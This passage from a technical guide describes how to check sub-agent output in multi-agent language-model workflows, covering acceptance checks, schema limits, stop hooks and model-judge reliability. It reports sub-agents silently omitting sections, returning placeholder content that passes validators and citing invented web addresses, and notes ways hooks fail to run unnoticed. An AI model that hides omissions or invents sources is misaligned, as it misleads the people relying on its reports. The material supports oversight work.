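How the orchestrator divides the table probably affects which errors appear. If each sub-agent handles one country, it is less likely to confuse Chile with Kenya, although it still can if a source page lists both. But twelve sub-agents may choose different years or definitions, so one returns real growth for 2024 and another a forecast for 2025. If each sub-agent handles one column for all countries, the definitions are more likely to match, but a sub-agent can again put values in the wrong row. None of these studies compared these two ways of dividing the table. With one sub-agent per country, every brief should at least specify the same year, unit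 and definition.

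## Which missing or substituted parts can a program detect?

A program can find that Uruguay is missing from the growth table by comparing the returned rows with the countries in the brief, without opening a source page or asking a model. An acceptance check is a test of this kind that output has to pass before anyone uses it. It works best when the brief lists every required part and sets minimum lengths, as the revised brief for the growth report does.

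### An acceptance check for the growth report

Suppose the sub-agent in the running example saved its faulty report to a file. The check could look like this:

```
SECTIONS  = {Investment, Trade, Employment, Prices,
             Public debt, Energy, Migration, Outlook}
COUNTRIES = {Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia,
             Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Peru, Uruguay, Vietnam}
PHRASES   = {"to be added", "see above", "in the full report"}

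check(stop_reason, path):
    if stop_reason is not "finished":  print "stopped early"
    if there is no file at path:       print "no file"; end

    sections, rows = split the file into sections and table rows
    names = headings of sections, ignoring capitals and spaces
    keys  = countries in rows, ignoring capitals and spaces

    for each x in SECTIONS - names:    print "missing section", x
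    for each x in COUNTRIES - keys:    print "missing row", x
    for each x in keys - COUNTRIES:    print "unrequested row", x
    for each x that occurs twice in names or in keys:

print "duplicate", x
    for each s in sections:
        if s has under 400 words:      print "too short", s
        if s contains one of PHRASES:  print "placeholder", s
```

The stop reason, which the surrounding software returns with the output, indicates whether the output ended normally, reached a length limit, or stopped because of an error. The minus sign means set difference, the items in the first list that are not in the second.

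For the faulty report, the program prints four lines:

```
missing section Public debt
missing section Migration
missing row Uruguay
too short Energy (20 words)
```

These are all the omissions and the substitution. The stop reason was normal because the sub-agent stopped on its own. The program prints nothing about Chile and Kenya because each country has a row with a rate.

| Test | Catches | Misses | Possible false alarm |
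| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Stop reason | Text cut off by a limit or an error | A sub-agent that simply stops after six sections | A report completed on the last permitted step |
| File exists | A report that the sub-agent never saved | A file that holds only a summary, or an old file of the same name | A complete report saved under another name |
| Section names | A missing heading | A heading above a summary | "Government debt" instead of "Public debt" |
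| Row keys | A missing or unrequested country | A wrong rate in the right row | "Egypt, Arab Rep." instead of "Egypt" |
| Duplicates | A section or country that appears twice | One country under two different names | A list of contents that repeats the headings |
| Length | Three sentences in place of a section | Padding, or 400 words on another subject | A complete section of 380 words |
| Placeholder phrases | "To be added" under a heading | Any wording that is not on the list | "See above" in an ordinary cross-reference |

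Some tests catch failures that others miss. The three sentences on energy pass the name test but fail the length test. If the sub-agent had repeated them twenty times, they would have passed both. A test for repeated sentences would catch that padding, but not 400 fluent words with little content.

Subtracting in both directions also reveals when the sub-agent has replaced Uruguay with another country, which a row count would miss.

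The program will probably report Egypt as missing from this table even though it has a row, because the sub-agent's brief specifies World Bank data, which lists the country as "Egypt, Arab Rep." The program would accept the World Bank's "Viet Nam" as "Vietnam" because it ignores spaces. A list of alternative names would help, but requiring standard three-letter country codes, such as EGY, as row keys is safer.

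Printing the word count of a short section also helps an orchestrator tell a slightly short section of 380 words from a 20-word summary.

### Answers that look like answers

Searching for placeholder phrases is the weakest of these tests, since someone has to guess the wording in advance. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), a study of memory software for language models, describes useless answers that passed a similar test. Two runs hit a usage limit, and the provider returned its limit message as the answer to all 500 questions. The researchers' program counted only blank answers, so it missed the limit messages. They changed the program to count every kind of non-answer.

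In another of their runs, a configuration error meant that the model received none of the stored memories it was supposed to use. It still answered all 500 questions, and the logs showed no error. This failure was harder to catch because no search for phrases would have found it. The researchers now check how many memories the model received before they grade anything. For the growth report, the equivalent would be to count the pages that the sub-agent opened. If it opened none, its twelve growth rates can only have come from memory.

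### Checking cells with arithmetic

A program can catch some swapped values if the table contains numbers that have to add up. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) uses this method on financial tables, where the usual risk is copying the right digits from the wrong column. According to the paper, proofreading doesn't catch this mistake because the person who made it misreads the table the same way again. In one of the paper's tables, revenue plus capital has to equal the total, so a script checks that sum in every row.

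The growth table has no such sum, but the brief could add one by asking for real GDP in the latest year (G₁) and in the year before (G₀). The rate then has to satisfy

rate = (G₁ / G₀ − 1) × 100

Suppose Chile's row lists a GDP of 250 billion dollars one year, 256 billion the next, and growth of 5.1 per cent. The two GDP figures give growth of 2.4 per cent, so a program that recalculates the rate would flag the row. But if the sub-agent swaps all of Chile's correct numbers with Kenya's, both rows pass, and only a comparison with the source pages would reveal the error.

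### What a schema guarantees

Developers can also require the sub-agent to return data that follows a schema, and have a program check that it does. For the growth table, the schema can require at least twelve rows, each with one of the twelve country names, a numeric rate, a year and a source.

Even this schema would accept a table with two rows for Chile and none for Uruguay. Giving each country its own required field, instead of asking for a list of rows, can prevent this. Validation then fails if Uruguay's field is absent.

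However, the field may be filled with worthless content. *TRACE* (Gupta and Godara, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers, sometimes with a table. When it failed to generate a table, it returned a placeholder row that satisfied the schema. This happened for 3 of 11 tables in one version and 2 of 11 in another. The researchers counted these tables as failures, but a validator alone would have accepted all 11.

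Because of several bugs, the system still produced valid output when its search index was empty, when every cell in a row was null, and when it answered every multiple-choice question with the same letter. The final version records each use of a placeholder. It also deletes rows that contain only nulls, which helps an acceptance check because a country with an empty row then appears in the set difference as missing.

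The brief for the growth report allows rows marked "not found", so the program should list them separately and not delete them or count them as finished.

*TRACE* also shows that formally valid data can contain many errors. The submitted answers passed the official validator, but the F1 for table rows was only 0.54, and on average 35 per cent of a table's cells were correct. Some rows failed because their keys were descriptive names instead of the expected ones, so even correct numbers under those keys counted as wrong.

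The system now fixes its row keys before it extracts any values. For one question that named four methods, an early version created a row for each paper in which it found them. The later version first lists the four methods and accepts only rows that match the list. The COUNTRIES list in the acceptance check works the same way. On the 11 development tables, row F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.41, but we can't attribute the whole gain to the list because the later version also had other improvements.

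### Identifiers instead of positions

When a sub-agent returns many short answers at once, the program has to match each answer to its question. It could match them by position, treating the seventh answer as the reply to question seven. But if the sub-agent skips question seven in a batch of twenty, the remaining thirteen answers each move up one place. The program then assigns all thirteen to the wrong questions, and only question twenty appears unanswered.

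Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, which tested 24 models on writing, checking and completing formal proofs. When a model returned a batch of answers, they matched each one to its problem by an explicit identifier rather than by position. They kept and flagged malformed answers, and reran those cases, typically at least three times.

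Keeping the malformed answers is useful even after a successful rerun. If the program discards them, nobody can later tell whether a sub-agent failed once in a hundred tasks or needed three attempts at every one.

The identifiers should come from the brief. If a sub-agent numbers its own answers, it can skip one of 20 questions and still number the rest from 1 to 19 without a gap. Matching by identifier also can't correct a wrong label, such as "Kenya" on a row that contains Chile's rate.

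### Can a model notice what is missing?

An orchestrator could also give the brief and the report to a model and ask whether anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this task. It gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to program code.

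The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, reached an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40.0 on code changes. Three of the models tried the reverse task, finding lines that the researchers had inserted, and scored at least 86. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could find all the deleted lines in one pass.

The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem when a model reviews a nearly complete report, where the typical fault is a single missing country.

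The researchers suspect that a deletion leaves nothing for the model's attention mechanism to act on. When they put the words "missing line" at every gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look. The result is another reason to have sub-agents keep a row for each missing item and write "not found" in it, so that a model or person reviewing the output has something to see.

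In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, using contracts, code changes and school mathematics. The models were again far from perfect at finding deletions, although they found inserted lines in code almost without error. Extended reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on the contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini.

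The study was mainly about text with stray spaces inside words, which often appear when software converts a PDF. A moderate number of these spaces made the models worse at finding deletions. The spaces would also make an exact comparison of names fail, since "Uru guay" doesn't match "Uruguay", but a program can remove all spaces before comparing. Neither study tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

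#### Missing facts in medical notes

A reviewer often has no earlier version of the text for comparison. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using summaries of medical consultations. A model read a consultation transcript and a note about it, then judged the note. The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes that are identical except for one error in one of the notes, either a missing fact or a false addition or alteration.

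The researchers tried eight ways of asking the model. For false additions and alterations, it gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. For missing facts, it did so in 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The task is even harder in practice, because a program has only one note to check. When the model had to answer yes or no on whether a note was both faithful and complete, it flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32 per cent of the complete ones. When it scored notes from 0 to 10 instead, it raised fewer false alarms but found hardly any omissions. The best scoring version flagged 8.3 per cent of the incomplete notes and 6.5 per cent of the complete ones.

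Splitting the check into steps worked better. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note, it flagged 24.6 per cent of the incomplete notes and only 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. When a single prompt contained the same procedure, the model flagged 36.9 per cent of the incomplete notes and 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. Both still missed most of the omissions. The eight simpler designs ran without extended reasoning, to match the cost limits of everyday use, so a slower and more expensive review might find more.

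#### When to use which

If the brief contains a closed list of names, a set difference is clearly better than asking a model what is missing. It finds every missing name, gives the same result each time and takes almost no compute. Its mistakes come from differences in naming. A model can help by judging whether, for example, "Government debt" is the same section as "Public debt", because models are better at questions about text that is present than about text that is missing.

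Some requirements give a program no fixed string to search for. For example, the section on prices may have to explain why inflation fell. The medical study suggests asking a model about each requirement separately instead of asking whether anything is missing. In this example, the question would be "Does this section explain why inflation fell?"

For an open-ended request, such as one for every country that has raised its tariffs since 2020, a program can only compare the output with a list compiled from separate searches.

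### Repairing only what is missing

Once the check has printed its four lines, the orchestrator can turn them into a short brief:

> Write the sections "Public debt", "Migration" and "Energy", with at least 400 words each, and the table row for Uruguay. The requirements of the original brief still apply. Return only these four parts.

Sending the whole report back with a request to improve it would put the finished parts at risk. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) tested a second step in which a model had to either support a draft answer with evidence or revise it. In a control sample, the model revised 19 of the 58 correct drafts and made 11 of them wrong. It corrected none of the drafts that were wrong to begin with. The step failed an acceptance rule set before the test, so the researchers rejected it. The test used short answers rather than report sections, but a sub-agent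 asked to revise eight sections could likewise damage the five good ones.

A program should then merge the new parts by identifier. It places each section under its own heading and Uruguay's row under Uruguay's key, and it rejects anything that wasn't requested in the repair brief. The old section on energy should stay in place until the new one passes the length test. After the merge, the program runs the full check again, since the repair may have introduced a duplicate.

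Some repairs need no new text. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (Venkat, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of repair on a platform where language models simulate people answering surveys. "Rematching" works with the answers a simulated respondent has already given, while "rerunning" asks the model again. Of 274 failures among about 197,000 answers (0.14 per cent, although the paper's abstract implies 0.4), the researchers repaired 273, nearly all of them by rerunning only the failed answers. Survey answers are much shorter than report sections, so repairs to a long text would probably succeed less often. For the growth report, rematching would mean renaming "Government debt" instead of generating a new section.

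#### How many attempts?

If each attempt supplies a missing part with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the part is still missing after k attempts is

(1 − q)^k

With q = 0.7, the chance is 30 per cent after one attempt, 9 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three. Later attempts therefore add little. If a blocked website is the cause, they add nothing unless the repair brief names another source.

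The limit on repeat requests should be fixed in advance. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) allows at most two requests for a final answer in the correct format, without giving the agent new evidence, and then records a failure. The study permits a full rerun only after a technical fault and always uses the latest run, without checking whether its answers are correct. Otherwise the researchers could repeat a run until they liked the result. An orchestrator could make the same mistake by asking again until a rate looks plausible.

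The final report should visibly mark anything still missing after the last attempt, for example with "Migration: not delivered after two attempts". The mark should also distinguish a rate the World Bank hasn't published from one a sub-agent failed to retrieve. Noumi and colleagues warn of a similar confusion in security tests. If a program can't evaluate an attack's outcome and records "attack failed", every later statistic makes the tested system look safer than it is. Similarly, an average growth rate for "the twelve countries" is wrong if the program silently calculated it from eleven.

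### Running the check when a sub-agent stops

The check can run automatically through a hook, a program that the surrounding software starts whenever a certain event occurs. In Claude Code, the event `SubagentStop` occurs when a sub-agent finishes. Developers can set up the hook for a whole session and limit it to sub-agents with a certain name, or write it into the file that defines one sub-agent. In that file the event is called `Stop`, and Claude Code converts it, according to Anthropic:

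```yaml
---
name: report-writer
description: Writes full reports from a brief
hooks:
  Stop:
    - hooks:
        - type: command
          command: "./scripts/check-report.sh"
---
```

The script needs the lists of sections and countries, so the orchestrator has to save them to a file along with the brief. If the orchestrator leaves Uruguay off the country list, the script will accept a table without Uruguay.

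When the script finds a gap, it can end with exit code 2, which signals a blocking error. In Anthropic's example, this code stops a database command and the sub-agent receives the script's error message. Microsoft's *Legacy Local hooks reference*, for the code editor VS Code, gives exit code 2 the same meaning. At a stop event, when the sub-agent is about to finish, a block keeps it working, so an error message such as "missing section Migration" can serve as its next instruction.

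According to *HOOKS README*, an unofficial list, the data that Claude Code passes to such a script includes the sub-agent's last message, the location of its transcript and a field called `stop_hook_active`, which shows whether the sub-agent is already continuing because of an earlier block. A script can use this field to prevent an endless loop, but the field doesn't count attempts, so a script that allows exactly two attempts has to keep its own count.

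A hook can also fail to run without anyone noticing. If the user hasn't marked the project folder as trusted, Claude Code starts the sub-agent but skips the hooks in its file and records this only in a debug log. It also ignores hooks in the files of sub-agents that come with a plugin. On macOS and Linux, a hook script without execute permission fails and blocks nothing. In VS Code, an exit code other than 0 or 2 produces a warning and the work continues, so a check that crashes could let a faulty report through. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's developer toolkit has a separate event, `StopFailure`, for a turn that ends with a server error.

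The absence of an error message therefore doesn't prove that the report passed. *TRACE*, by contrast, writes its output only after every check has succeeded. The growth report can have the same protection if the program that copies the text into the final document runs the acceptance check itself and copies the text only once the check passes or the gaps are visibly marked.

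## How can the sources be checked, and how far can a model judge be trusted?

The acceptance check can't detect that the growth rates for Chile and Kenya are swapped, because it covers only the report. Checking every claim against its source would reveal the swap but take a lot of time. It makes sense to run the checks that a program can finish in seconds first, and save those that need judgement for the claims that pass.

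### Five checks on Kenya's growth rate

Suppose the sub-agent had the revised brief, which asks for a quotation with each rate. Kenya's row gives 2.4 per cent for 2025, links to a page about Kenya's economy and quotes "Real GDP grew by 2.4 per cent in 2025". But the sub-agent took the rate and the quotation from a page about Chile, and it left out the country's name even though the brief required it. In a second version of the mistake, Kenya's row also links to the page about Chile.

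| Check | Link to Kenya's page | Link to Chile's page | What can pass wrongly |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The address is in the retrieval log | Passes | Passes | A page that the sub-agent opened but that doesn't give the rate |
| The page opens | Passes | Passes | An error message or an empty frame that loads normally |
| The quotation is on the page, word for word | Fails | Passes | Genuine words about something else |
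| The quotation supports the claim | – | Probably passes | A forecast, if the quotation omits the word "forecast" |
| Country, year and unit match | – | Fails | A figure that the source itself has wrong |

A text search is enough to find the first version of the mistake. In the second version, everything matches except the country. A program can check the country if the source is a table with labelled rows. In running text, the country's name may be several paragraphs above the quotation, and then a person or a model has to read the page.

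None of the five checks tests whether the source is reliable. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks source reliability together with the claim, the citation and the passage.

### What the log and the server can show

The retrieval log is the record of everything that a sub-agent's tools returned. *Wayfinder* (2026) describes a system that stores a cited document only if its identifier appears there. If I is the set of cited identifiers and D the set of documents that the tools returned, the accepted citations are

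C = I ∩ D

An invented address fails this test without anyone having to open it. A program can usually read the log from the sub-agent's transcript. Before comparing addresses, the program should remove differences such as a "www" at the start, or it will reject pages that the sub-agent did open.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, compares cited links with the browsing history in the same way. It also tests whether the information in the finished document could have come from the pages the agent visited. This test exposes answers the agent gave from memory, but it would accept 2.4 per cent for Kenya, because the sub-agent visited a page with that number.

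It is hard to check whether a page opens, because a web server can return status code 200, which means success, without sending the page's main content. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages with a simple program in October 2026. About 60 per cent came back with status 200, but 20.9 per cent of those were automatically labelled as lacking the main content. Some contained only a menu because a script loads the article's text later, and others contained a test for bots or the site's homepage instead of the article. Zhang also requested random addresses that didn't exist, and 13.1 per cent of the sites that answered returned 200 for them.

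Failed downloads distort the later checks, because a judge given a bot test instead of the article will report a false citation. Zhang fetched the sources behind 6,156 pairs of claims and citations from an older dataset. When every HTTP 200 response counted as a real page, 21.9 per cent of the sources that had once supported their claim appeared to have stopped doing so. After Zhang set aside the unusable responses, the figure was 5.8 per cent.

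Three simple rules caught 86 per cent of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the usable ones. They flag a response if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects from a specific page to the homepage, or closely resembles what the site returns for a random address. With random addresses excluded from the sample, the rules caught 79 per cent of the unusable responses.

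The opposite mistake is to reject a page because the site blocks programs. Zhang met such blocks on 25.7 per cent of the cited sources. *LongSearchEval* (2026) therefore records access failures separately from pages that don't support the claim. Its verifier may read only the cited pages. If it could search for others, it might find the right figure elsewhere and approve a wrong citation.

### Invented addresses and dead ones

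Outsiders who study commercial products don't have the retrieval log. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* instead uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The study covers ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, and three models on questions from experts in 32 fields. The procedure has two steps:

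1. A program requests each address. An error code or a failed connection means that the address doesn't work. Code 403, a refusal, doesn't count, because it usually comes from sites that block programs.
2. The program looks up each failed address in the archive. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is dead. If it has none, the researchers count the address as invented.

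The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses that don't work | Invented | Dead |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

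Across all ten systems, between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent of links were invented. The repair depends on whether a link is dead or invented. Dead links suggest that the system searched the web but used an outdated index. The four OpenAI models with ordinary search had no dead links, which suggests that they sometimes wrote addresses from memory.

The researchers call their estimates lower bounds, but the method can err in both directions. A real page counts as invented if the archive never saved it and it has since disappeared. An invented address counts as working if it belongs to one of the sites that return 200 for every address. In a legal example from *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5 couldn't find a cited decision in a database of court opinions. It then found a court filing that quoted the decision, searched a second database without success, and rightly concluded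 that absence from both databases didn't prove the decision was invented.

The researchers also built a correction tool called urlhealth, which performs the two steps on request. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 used it while answering 435 questions and could replace any address it flagged. The share of non-working addresses fell from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini and from 16.0 to 0.6 for GPT-5.1. The much smaller gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5 per cent of its addresses still did not work at the end.

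Between 10 and 20 per cent of the addresses remained "unknown", mostly because sites blocked the program or limited its requests. The researchers took 600 such addresses from an earlier run and opened them in a real browser, where 89 per cent belonged to pages or sites that still worked.

These are large improvements in whether the links work, but the study didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model that has to replace a dead link might choose any working page on the same subject, which would turn an obvious error into a hidden one. If the orchestrator asks for a new address, it should ask for a new quotation too.

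### From a working link to a supported claim

A program can search a page for a quotation after making spaces, line breaks and dashes uniform. Exact matching of this kind decided 94.1 per cent of fields without a model in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which compares bibliography fields with their correct values. Paraphrases take more work to check. Hirsch and colleagues, who trace errors back to the agent at fault, advised their annotators to search for reworded versions of a sentence because the source might not contain the exact words.

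Once the quotation is found, a model usually judges whether it supports the claim. This is called the entailment check. The instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026) are a good template. Under them, the model must split a claim into its factual parts, keep all names, numbers, dates and qualifiers, and use only the supplied sources. A paraphrase counts as support, but a shared topic or a plausible inference doesn't.

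*Cited but Not Verified* shows how much this check adds to the earlier ones. Fourteen models answered 130 research questions with reports that included links. One program split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations, and another fetched the cited pages. The study then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the stated facts. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

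| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked and nearly all led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the pages supported what the report said. Someone who clicks on a few links and glances at the pages would greatly overestimate how well the sources support such a report.

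More searching made the problem worse. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 use its tools 150 times instead of twice, the share of supported facts fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent. The reports from two tool calls presumably contained few citations, so the starting percentages are imprecise, but both models' scores fell over most of the range. The quotation requirement is therefore more important in a brief that allows 80 searches, like the one for the growth report, than in one that allows five.

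The scores probably understate the true support. When a citation stands at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it was meant to cover them. The judge compares a sentence with each of its sources separately, so a sentence that two pages support only in combination fails against both. Uncertain judgments also get no credit. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

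### A proposal to record the evidence for each claim

All these checks reconstruct a link between claim and evidence that the sub-agent could have recorded while working. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research agents record that link for every claim. The record is a graph with three kinds of nodes: sources with the relevant excerpt, steps of reasoning, and claims in the final text. Labelled connections between nodes show, for example, that an excerpt supports or contradicts a claim.

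Four measures then describe how easy the report is to audit:

- *Provenance coverage*: the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness*: the share of citations whose source supports the claim, as judged by an entailment score above a set threshold.
- *Contradiction transparency*: the share of contradictions between sources that the report mentions.
- *Audit effort*: the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

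In the eleven-row growth table, every rate has a link, so coverage is 1.00. Two of the links don't support their rates, so soundness is 9/11, or 0.82. The third measure would be lower if the World Bank and Kenya's statistics office disagreed about a rate and the report gave only one figure.

Rasheed and colleagues haven't tested the proposal. Their paper is a perspective with one worked example, in which four sources and three claims yield perfect scores with a graph and poor ones without it. They argue that checking during the writing is better than checking afterwards, but they report no experiment comparing the two. Measuring soundness also requires a reliable judge of whether sources support claims, and measuring contradiction transparency requires someone to find all the contradictions first.

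The core idea works without the full graph. A table column that gives the quotation and where it appears lets readers trace each rate to its source, and makes it more realistic for an expert to check each claim in a few minutes.

### How often do model judges agree with people?

Model judges do well when they compare one claim with one short quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each read 70 medical claims, each paired with a quotation, and labelled whether the quotation fully supported, partly supported or did not support the claim. The model agreed with one person on 91.4 per cent of the pairs and with the other on 88.6 per cent. The two people agreed with each other on 91.4 per cent. Whenever the model disagreed with a person, the model was stricter.

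Even GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, agreed closely with human majority labels on five classification tasks in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) (kappa 0.79 to 0.88).

Whole reports are harder to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked research reports by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with scores from a benchmark whose judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates both content and citations. The scores agreed with the experts 51.6 per cent of the time, but the experts agreed with one another only 55.0 per cent. Overall rankings show little about citations in particular, so the researchers recommend that experts also label each aspect of quality separately.

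Before relying on a model judge, it helps to know whether it tends to be too strict, which wastes time, or too lenient, which lets errors through. Small differences in the instructions can change this tendency. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the criterion for overstatement more strictly. In the study of bibliography entries, the judge counted a preprint's identifier as an error where a person recognised another version of the same work.

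Some reported agreement rates are also weaker evidence than they look. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people saw the judge's scores and its reasons, and called 97.5 per cent of them reasonable. Agreement is easier to get this way than by having people score independently and then comparing, because a well-argued explanation can persuade someone who would have decided differently.

Something similar may have happened in Zhang's study. Working alone, Zhang agreed with a model reviewer on the usability of 47 out of 57 pages. After discussing the other ten with the model, Zhang accepted its label for all of them. Some of Zhang's original labels were clear mistakes, such as judging the live site instead of the downloaded text, but only the initial 47 out of 57 measures independent agreement.

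### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

A model judge that agrees with people on average may still miss a particular writer's errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), model judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. The effect is strongest for models from the same provider. If the sub-agent mistakes fiscal-year growth for calendar-year growth, a judge running on the same model may well make the same mistake.

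Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ten judges and ρ = 0.21, this gives 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Three such judges would be worth about 2.1 independent ones. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that their errors were correlated too, even with the vendors' more capable versions.

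A judge that is given the quotation relies less on what it learned in training, so shared errors should matter less than in these tests, which didn't focus on citations. A text search for the quotation avoids shared errors, which is another reason to run the simple checks first.

### Does a separate instance find more than self-review?

Anthropic and Cursor advise having a separate sub-agent check finished work. A plausible reason is that models often fail to correct their own errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites earlier work in which 14 open models could correct errors in text that came from someone else but, on average, failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the same errors in their own output.

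Song tested the idea with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| New instance with the text only | 27.1% | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 27.1 |
| New instance with the text and the original request | 21.8% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.7 |

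The new instance did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single self-review (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, based on one of three runs. Song later withdrew two of these claims and excluded a self-review run whose records might not have been genuine model output.

The corrected version also fixed a misattribution. The first version had credited the earlier work on self-correction with two percentages that don't appear in it.

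None of the reviewers found even a third of the errors, and none had the sources, so what a reviewer has to work with matters more than whether it is a new instance. A new instance given only the growth table can't detect that Kenya's rate of 2.4 per cent is wrong. Rasheed and colleagues also point out that a reviewer given the same selected evidence as the writer may confirm that the text matches the evidence but miss an error in the selection.

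A useful reviewer therefore needs the cited pages, just as the critic for table errors needed the original table. It also needs a specific question for each claim, because a general instruction to be thorough did little to help the verifying agents in MAST.

### What can a spot check find?

A person who doesn't have time to check every row can check some at random. If a table has N rows, K of them are wrong and the person checks n, the chance of finding at least one wrong row is

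P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the chance that all the chosen rows are correct. Once the growth table has all twelve rows, two of them are wrong. Checking three rows gives a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong row (1 − 120/220), and checking six gives a 77 per cent chance (1 − 210/924).

| Rows checked, out of 12 | One wrong row | Two wrong rows | Four wrong rows |
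| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 3 | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| 6 | 50% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 75% | 95% | 100% |

With twelve rows, it is better to check them all. In a large table, the number of rows checked matters much more than their share of the total. If 20 of 1,000 rows are wrong, checking 30 rows finds at least one wrong row about 46 per cent of the time, and checking 150 does so about 96 per cent of the time. The 46 per cent is nearly the same as the chance when checking three rows out of twelve.

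The formula holds only if the rows are chosen at random and the person notices every error in them. A program should choose the rows, because a sub-agent asked for a few examples may pick those with the clearest sources. If the person recognises a wrong row only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of detecting the swap with three rows falls from 45 to 37 per cent.

A model judge with the same 80 per cent success rate can read all twelve rows. If its misses are independent, it will flag at least one of the two wrong rows 96 per cent of the time, far more often than a perfect reader who checks three. It will also flag some correct rows. A person can then check the flagged rows and a few random ones that the judge accepted, which is the only way to find out what the judge misses. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges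 are and which mistakes they share.
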